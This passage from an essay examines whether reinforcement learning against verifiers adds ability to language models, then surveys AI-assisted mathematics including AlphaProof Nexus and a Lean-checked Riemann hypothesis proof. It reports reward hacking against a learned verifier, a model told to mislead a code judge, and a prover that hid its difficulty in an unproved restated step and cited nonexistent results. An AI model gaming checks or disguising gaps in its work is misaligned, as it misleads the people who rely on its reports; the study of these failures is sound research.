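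A judge can overrate attempts that weren't meant to deceive it. When Reddy M and Karmakar had language models judge code, a model instructed to mislead the judge failed to raise its scores. But choosing the highest-scored attempts from a set of honest ones turned up some that the judge had greatly overrated. A stronger judge was harder to fool this way.

In another experiment, a language model was trained with GRPO against a fixed learned verifier. Its reward climbed while its real success, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. In a second run, the verifier was continually retrained on real results for a tenth of the attempts, and the model ended with six times the real success of the first run. A weak verifier can therefore remain useful if something more reliable keeps correcting it. These were small experiments, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest models.

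### When the teacher can be weaker than the student

A verifier can be used to train a system to do a task better than any person, even if the verifier can't do the task itself. Lean's kernel can't discover proofs and unit tests can't write programs, but they can check what a system produces. The ideas come from the system's own attempts, and the verifier only has to select among them. This works if the system sometimes succeeds and the verifier is sound, meaning that it passes almost no wrong attempts, even when training pushes the system to exploit its flaws.

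When both conditions hold, the grader ceiling does not apply. The people who write the theorem statements or tests still determine what the system learns to do, but their skill at the task does not limit how well the system performs.

A system can learn from a checker only if some of its attempts succeed. AlphaZero met this requirement from the start, because even random games produce winners. Random text would almost never contain a valid proof, so language models rely on earlier training on human work to make a first success likely enough. Developers can also start with easier problems or split a hard theorem into smaller ones that Lean can check separately.

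Another remedy is to give partial credit, which Verma recommends when the reward is stuck at zero. But partial credit makes reward hacking easier, because a model may learn to collect it without finishing the task. Verma suggests giving the extra rewards only when the final answer is correct, but then a model that never gets a correct answer would still get no reward. For the hardest problems, progress depends on whether practice at problems a model solves 1% of the time also raises its chances on those it solves once in a million attempts.

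## Whether feedback adds ability or only brings out what a model already has

A verifier can reinforce only the attempts a model makes. Sceptics conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a language model to do reliably what it could already do rarely. On this view, the "base" model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, sets the ceiling. Base models learn mostly from human text, so this would bring back the data ceiling in a weaker form.

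To test whether training adds ability or only makes rare successes common, researchers compare pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, before and after training. Pass@1 should rise in either case, but pass@k at large k should rise only if training adds ability.

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a base model solves 80 on 2% of attempts and the rest never. Its pass@1 is 1.6%, but its pass@256 is about 80%. If a trained model solves 60 of those 80 problems on half of its attempts and the rest never, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@256 is 60%. The trained model does much better with one attempt but worse with 256.

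### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion, before and after reinforcement learning. They also tested models on programming and on problems with diagrams, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds.

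They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on olympiad-style problems as training went on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

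Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation, in which a model imitates worked solutions from a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. So these networks could learn to solve more problems, but training on their own attempts did not teach them to.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment that also supports the sceptics. Random or incorrect rewards improved one model family's mathematics scores. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement it produced must have come from something the models could already do.

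### Lucky guesses

Pass@k at a very large k can reward luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the answer at least once.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing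 because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

The reward in this training depended only on the answer. Wen and colleagues explain that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so on average training reinforces it more. But the trained model did not improve on Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

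Guessing probably explains only part of the crossing. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Their curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a lucky guess would almost never pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from one pair of models and a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, November 2026) still described the question as debated.

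### Longer training and different starting points

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and stopped before the models really began to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reports some loss in pass@k.

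The strongest sceptical evidence of 2026 includes a test of ProRL's second version. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, giving each model eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, which means reaching an answer before the length limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished;
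- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction.

Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. When the length limit was tight, most of the gain came from finishing, and the starting models closed much of the gap when they could write more. On one group of problems, training raised accuracy from 44% to 68% at a limit of 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the starting models scored 80% on the same problems with 64,000 tokens. When the limit was loose, the gain came mostly from reliability.

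For ProRL's second version, the whole gain on physics at the length limit used in its training came from finishing more answers. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no correlation (0.13) with a stricter measure of reach, which counts against the idea that longer training is enough to extend it. But all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, and Yang notes that distillation had widened what those models could do, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

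Whether reinforcement learning adds ability seems to depend on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model partway through its original training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school-level mathematics problems. When the same model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at what it could already do.

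Tasks that involve many actions may also leave more for a model to learn. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents to answer questions. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher than the best of the base model's 16. *KARL* treats this as evidence of learning beyond the base model, but 16 attempts is too few to be sure. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, many base models were behind their trained versions at 16 attempts but overtook them when given more.

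### No success, no signal

The methods in these experiments have trouble extending what a model can do because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a model has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, 98.4% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

Information theory gives a limit on what a pass-or-fail result can teach. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in its result, in bits, is

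H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 50%, each result carries one bit of information, like a coin toss. At 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits because it is so unlikely, but 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, and each failure carries almost none. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, with successes contributing about 0.0100 and failures about 0.0014.

| Success rate | Information per result | Groups of eight with no success |
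|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 99.2% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 99.999% |

A model needs about 90 attempts to get one bit of information from feedback on a problem it solves 0.1% of the time, and about 47,000 if it solves the problem once in a million tries. Learning by imitation doesn't require these attempts. If a model gives each word of a 1,000-word solution a probability of one half, it gets 1,000 bits from reading that solution.

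While a hard problem provides no training signal, training on easier problems keeps changing the network. Zhou argues that these changes can destroy a rare solution before the model ever samples and reinforces it, which would explain why pass@256 falls. In his experiments, ordinary training lost an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved only rarely. He then changed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on any problem where eight attempts by the base model had all failed. The number of lost problems fell to 91, and pass@256 on a separate test rose to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

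Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a fault in the training method that researchers can repair. Zhou does not claim that his repair finds solutions the base model lacked. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a more general limit on methods that learn only from pass-or-fail results. In the worst case, any such method may need exponentially many results to improve significantly on the base model. The proof doesn't show that ordinary problems are this hard, but it rules out a guarantee that fewer results will always be enough.

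### Making the first success likelier

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much can depend on a few early successes. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. The models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

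Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The share of problems solved on a single attempt stayed at zero for two models and rose from zero to 48% for the third, a Gemma model. According to the training records, the Gemma model had solved only six of 2,000 training problems before this stage, even with 64 attempts at each. The other two models also improved greatly after Qu first showed them 100 to 300 worked combinations.

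Developers can create those first successes by ordering problems from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the weaker model learned from them before being trained with reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds.

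Reinforcement learning combined with a teacher raised average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points on three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, but about 38 that the base models had solved were no longer solved. This is the best evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though the main comparison does not separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

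A teacher's help can also be temporary. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to program in Q, a language for financial databases with little public code. They put worked examples in front of half the training problems at first, then gradually withdrew them. The base model solved none of the test problems. It solved 5.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.3% after training with the examples, although it saw no examples during the test. The method failed on some other tasks. With a different training algorithm, it reduced success at manipulating grids of numbers from 8.7% to 1.7%.

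A system can learn without a teacher by practising on easier variants of a problem. If it can't prove a theorem, it might first prove a special case, and DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. Progress stalls when the easier versions leave out whatever made the original hard.

A model can also set its own problems and keep those it solves about half the time, because those results carry the most information. Self-play does something similar in chess and Go. In other domains, the model also needs a way to check which answers are right. If it treats its most common answer as correct, it will reinforce any mistake it makes consistently. It may also write problems that are hard only because they are tedious, such as very long sums, and learn little from them.

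Search helps most when a checker can test parts of an attempt before it is complete. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries on average. If a checker can confirm each choice before the model makes the next, the model needs about ten tries per choice, or a hundred in all. Consistent with this, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that, with frequent and correct rewards, a model can learn behaviour that its base model almost never produces. Such checkers are hard to build. Lean, for example, can confirm that a step in a proof is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem.

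### What would count as a new ability

Qu distinguishes three things training might do. It can amplify a solution the model sometimes finds, combine skills the model has but can't yet put together, or supply a missing skill. Amplification is closest to what sceptics mean by bringing out an existing ability. Abilities gained in the other two ways can more reasonably be called new.

Whether feedback adds ability or only brings out what a model already has depends on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle the base model can already produce every solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random words would eventually form a correct solution. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero gained no ability from self-play, since random moves would very occasionally produce a champion's game.

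A more useful test is whether the trained model reliably solves new problems, with sound reasoning, that the base model fails in as many attempts as anyone could practically run. Crediting feedback alone would also require ruling out a teacher that supplied the method. None of these experiments clearly passes the whole test. Wen and colleagues come close, but they gave the base model only 1,024 attempts, and a large laboratory could run many more.

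Even if feedback only amplifies what a model can already do, making a one-in-a-million result routine matters a great deal in practice. At one cent per attempt, the average cost of a success falls from $10,000 to two cents if the success rate rises to 50%. Successes also become easier to recognise, because an imperfect verifier has far fewer wrong answers to pass by mistake.

A model can also use a routine success as a step in solving a harder problem. If a problem needs two ideas that each occur to a model independently once in a million attempts, the model will have both about once in a trillion attempts. If training makes each idea work 90% of the time, the model will have both 81% of the time, and training can then reinforce success at the harder problem. Repeating this process could take a model far beyond anything its base model could have found by sampling. AlphaGo Zero improved from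 random play through similar small steps. In Yue and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the model lost rare solutions faster than it gained new ones.

Even if the sceptics are right that feedback only brings out what a model already has, performance is limited to what the base model could find in an enormous number of attempts, and nothing fixes that limit at human level. Whether its training created the ability or only brought it out, OpenAI's system solved two problems in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

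## What feedback and proof checking have achieved in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test than the AtCoder finals, because nobody has solved them. They also suit systems that learn from feedback, since Lean can check a proof even if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true. At the end of 2025, AI systems were solving a few little-known open problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem.

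Developers can use Lean at different stages. In training, its results determine which attempts to reinforce, and so change the model. During the search for a proof, its error messages help the model repair a faulty draft. After the search, Lean confirms that the finished proof is correct. A published Lean proof shows that this last check succeeded, but doesn't by itself show how the model acquired its ability.

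### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof, which solved olympiad problems in 2024, has the best-documented training loop. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method, and its developers published a fuller account in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved, each move is a Lean tactic, and the player wins when there is nothing left to prove.

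The loop needs a large supply of problems, but people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each problem. Some translations will change a problem's meaning or make it false. This does little harm, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. If a translation leaves out "positive" and the statement then fails for −1, finding that counterexample is still useful practice.

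AlphaProof then searches for a proof. Its network suggests tactics, and the search explores the promising ones, much as AlphaZero explores moves. But a chess player needs only one good move, whereas a tactic can split a statement into several parts that all need proofs. Suppose AlphaProof has to show that, for every whole number n,

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The tactic for induction replaces this with two smaller goals. One is to show that the formula holds for n = 0, which is trivial because both sides are 0. The other is to show that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, which comes down to the algebra

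n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by the DeepMind researcher Julian Schrittwieser, when a proof splits into several goals, AlphaProof's search scores the split by its hardest goal. An average would be misleading, because a proof with nine easy goals and one impossible goal still fails.

AlphaProof trains its network on each proof or disproof that Lean accepts. The improved network generates better tactics, so the next search can solve harder problems and produce more proofs for training. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

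During the olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems, such as special cases or versions with an added assumption, and DeepMind ran the same loop on them. Each proof of a variation trained the network a little further, until AlphaProof found a full solution to the original problem.

People translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. Feedback from proof checking had therefore brought a system to the level of very good students, but only unsolved problems could show whether such systems can go further than mathematicians have.

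### Searching for proofs of open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing problems, and an online catalogue lists more than 1,200 by him and his collaborators. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 open problems from the catalogue that then had a Lean statement in a public collection. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

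In the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with the theorem and a gap where the proof should be. Gemini drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini revises the draft. If a session ends with gaps remaining, Gemini leaves notes for the next session. The full version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared pool of unfinished drafts. Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so another Gemini model compares the drafts and assigns them Elo ratings.

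One of the nine problems, open since 1996, illustrates the reasoning involved. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...), and let B be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The question was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes.

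They don't, and the proof uses powers of 3 and powers of 4 that are close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, and any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing. AlphaProof Nexus found a way to combine gaps at many scales, which showed that the share sometimes gets arbitrarily close to zero.

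Nobody guided the search, but experts checked after each success that the Lean statement matched the original question. For two problems, the system first proved a version that used "density" in the wrong sense, then solved the corrected version too.

AlphaProof Nexus failed on the other 344 problems. If each failure cost as much as a success, the researchers paid for about 39 attempts per solution. In failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. A hurried reader might have missed these flaws in an ordinary written proof, but Lean does not accept a proof with a gap.

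Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the nine solved problems to the simple version, which has no access to AlphaProof. It also solved all nine, although the harder ones cost more. Lean's feedback during the search was therefore enough for these problems, without a prover specially trained on Lean. The comparison doesn't show how the two versions would differ on problems the full version failed to solve.

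*Eureka* (2026) reports a similar result for a public proof-finding service. The service's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no task-specific training but proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean collection based on an American university competition. Developers may already have used checkable mathematics to train the general models, so these results don't mean that training with a checker is unnecessary.

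Other systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and leave formal checking for later. DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems autonomously in December 2025. One of them, posed in 1980, concerned conditions that make an infinite sum irrational. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a separate system that later turned the paper on this problem into 8,513 lines of Lean. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) also reports the resolution of a long-standing Erdős problem in combinatorial geometry, the study of how points, lines and other shapes can be arranged.

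A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system succeeds. The First Proof tests are more informative because mathematicians choose ten problems in advance. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that for seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof, using models available in late May. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had already solved them, so the result is evidence of expert ability but not of anything beyond it.

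### From Navier–Stokes to OpenAI's bulk release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems selected by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that blowup can happen (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). The company published a manuscript and a Lean proof.

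At about the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a related proof of blowup for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In their version, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) notes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that they built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The strategy is to start with one flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly varying waves. Tao (2026) explained that the slower parts of the flow amplify each new wave exponentially, while the wave has almost no effect on them. The wave becomes dominant just in time to amplify the next one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this strategy work with a rougher force. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth, with significant input from AI, and verified the argument in Lean.

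Tao added that outside events had forced the two to publish far earlier than planned. OpenAI's announcement started a debate about who deserved credit and how much people and machines had each contributed. Buckmaster, who was involved in the dispute, still called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". People had clearly developed much of the approach behind his and Alpöge's result, but that doesn't settle how much OpenAI's system depended on the same work.

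Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof does not correspond to the written one. Lean verified only the Lean version, so the written argument may not have been checked by any program.

By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had also proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean proof. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then turns this into an exact solution. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations and wrote it up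 in a form that people can read.

OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October. Torres, citing *Quanta Magazine*, reports that most came from a single prompt, so people contributed little to those proofs beyond the question. Checking took longer, and on 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that many of the results had not yet gone through the standard tests for Lean proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that, within a month, AI-generated work included claimed advances on four Millennium Prize Problems. Its author, who is otherwise critical, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct.

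AI also helped put older mathematics into a form that computers could check. Voss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the computer-checked version required translating a large body of modern number theory into a formal language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require such translation on a much larger scale.

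### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

This puts a tight limit on the irregularity of the primes. Write P(x) for the number of primes up to x. A smooth formula called li(x) gives a good estimate of P(x), and the hypothesis implies that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

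|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π).

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million there, and the actual error is about 38,000. Without a proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors for enormous values of x. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, which still allowed infinitely many exceptions.

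*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) reports that in October mathematicians were also discussing a proof that ruled out "Siegel zeroes". These are hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's claim to a family of similar functions.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of both the original and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced using an internal version of Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. The statement includes a timeline that runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

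The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there can be at most d points. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each point, the limit falls to d/m.

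A polynomial's repeated zeros are easy to detect because its derivative is also zero there, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, which come from a different part of number theory. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

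Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the announcement was four pages long. Alpöge did not publish a paper with the argument but released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

Mathematicians and programmers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement means what it should, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that the proof is valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have made the theorem easier to prove by rewording it.

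Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. These checkers were used because a bug in Lean's kernel had let a false proof through in July. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Its creator, Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, but that he had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to.

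All these checks concern the finished proof, so they don't show how Anthropic trained Claude. DeepMind has described how it used Lean's proof checks to train AlphaProof, but Tao notes that the inner workings of proprietary models are a corporate secret. The Riemann proof is excellent evidence of what a mathematician can achieve with AI, but weaker evidence that training with a proof checker made this possible.

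### Whether AI now exceeds the best mathematicians

Experts had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps their most difficult intellectual pursuit. He compares it with "Move 37", a surprising move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.

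Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He is responding to the suspicion that AI had merely solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Few people expected a solution so soon. A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters were predicting one in 2035, and in July they had predicted the 2040s.

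Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that AI did not prove the hypothesis alone. Alpöge guided the work over several months, and Marcus thinks that current AI could not have succeeded without that guidance. Alpöge's own account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, but it is harder to know whether it was indispensable without a serious attempt by the same model on its own. The proof does show that an expert working with AI can do something that no expert had managed without it.

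The nine Erdős problems and OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, because people gave much less guidance. But most of these problems had attracted far less effort than the Riemann hypothesis, and a good mathematician might have solved some of them in a few months. That is less plausible for the 1970 problem that AlphaProof Nexus solved, because mathematicians had already studied it in several papers.

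A list of open problems also favours AI over people, because it leaves out every problem that people have solved. If AI solves nine problems on such a list, it beats the human score of zero, but it might have failed at thousands of problems that people have solved. Tao warns that laboratories announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the computing cost. A fair test would give new problems to leading mathematicians and AI systems under the same conditions.

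AI also relied on much human work. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians depend on their predecessors too, so this reliance doesn't show that the achievement falls short of human ability.

The Riemann proof counts against the simple form of the data ceiling. No text contained a proof of the hypothesis, so the model's training data did not limit it to theorems that people had already proved. The abstraction barrier is harder to assess, since an argument of this size might combine only known concepts in new ways. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say whether it contains a new concept.

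Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been trying to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. The draft briefly seemed to weaken the case further, because if it were correct, people would have been about to reach the same result on their own. Torres reports that Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months and that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned.

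About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in Masullo's argument, found with the help of AI models. By 25 November, according to Mowshowitz, Masullo described the manuscript as far from ready. It is therefore an unfinished attempt at a second proof, though Masullo may still be able to repair it.

### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that AI has really solved problems such as Navier–Stokes. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which explains to mathematicians why the theorem is true and gives them ideas they can use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, which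 they consider an answer but not a solution.

They accept that Lean provides certainty, and they point out that an inspiring argument with gaps can also hold a field back. But they complain that mathematicians wanted understanding from the Millennium problems, and that it was not clear whether OpenAI's proof provided any.

Tao takes a similar view in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which he wrote before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He argues that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Mathematicians must also explain a result, absorb it into their own work and eventually find the right way to present it in textbooks. If AI makes proofs abundant, they will pile up at these later stages.

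Tao also worries about the effects on research. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, he argued that the Navier–Stokes problem had little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already model fluids well (Tao, 2026). He saw much of its value in the new mathematics that people might develop to solve it, and argued that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

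Some mathematicians are less worried. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes one who says the machines' proofs are badly written but not unreadable, and expects this to be a temporary annoyance. It also reports that Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers think only the order has changed, with understanding now coming after the proof instead of before it. These replies concerned the Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians might digest in weeks. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects digesting the Riemann proof to take years. Alpöge thinks others will simplify that proof enormously, perhaps very soon.

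A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Yates points out that hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis, however obscure, establishes all of them without that assumption. Even a failed proof can help. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that mathematicians working with AlphaProof Nexus learned from its unsuccessful attempts, because the formal drafts showed exactly which steps were missing.

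Mathematicians have begun working to understand the Riemann hypothesis proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers and no recognition from the Clay Institute. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

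De Toffoli and Duede's objection concerns explaining proofs, so it doesn't show that AI is worse than people at proving theorems. Current AI still explains proofs less well than good human authors do. Tao finds that it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ideas, or even obscures them. He expects it to improve considerably, but calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than correctness. A reader has to judge whether an explanation makes a proof clear, since Lean can confirm only that every step is valid.

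## Whether progress carries over to work that is hard to check

Programs cannot reliably check many kinds of work, such as explaining a proof clearly, advising a client, planning a company's strategy or choosing which scientific question to study. On what might be called the restricted view, feedback loops produce superhuman systems only where checking is easy. AI would then surpass people at mathematics and programming but stay near or below human level at most other work.

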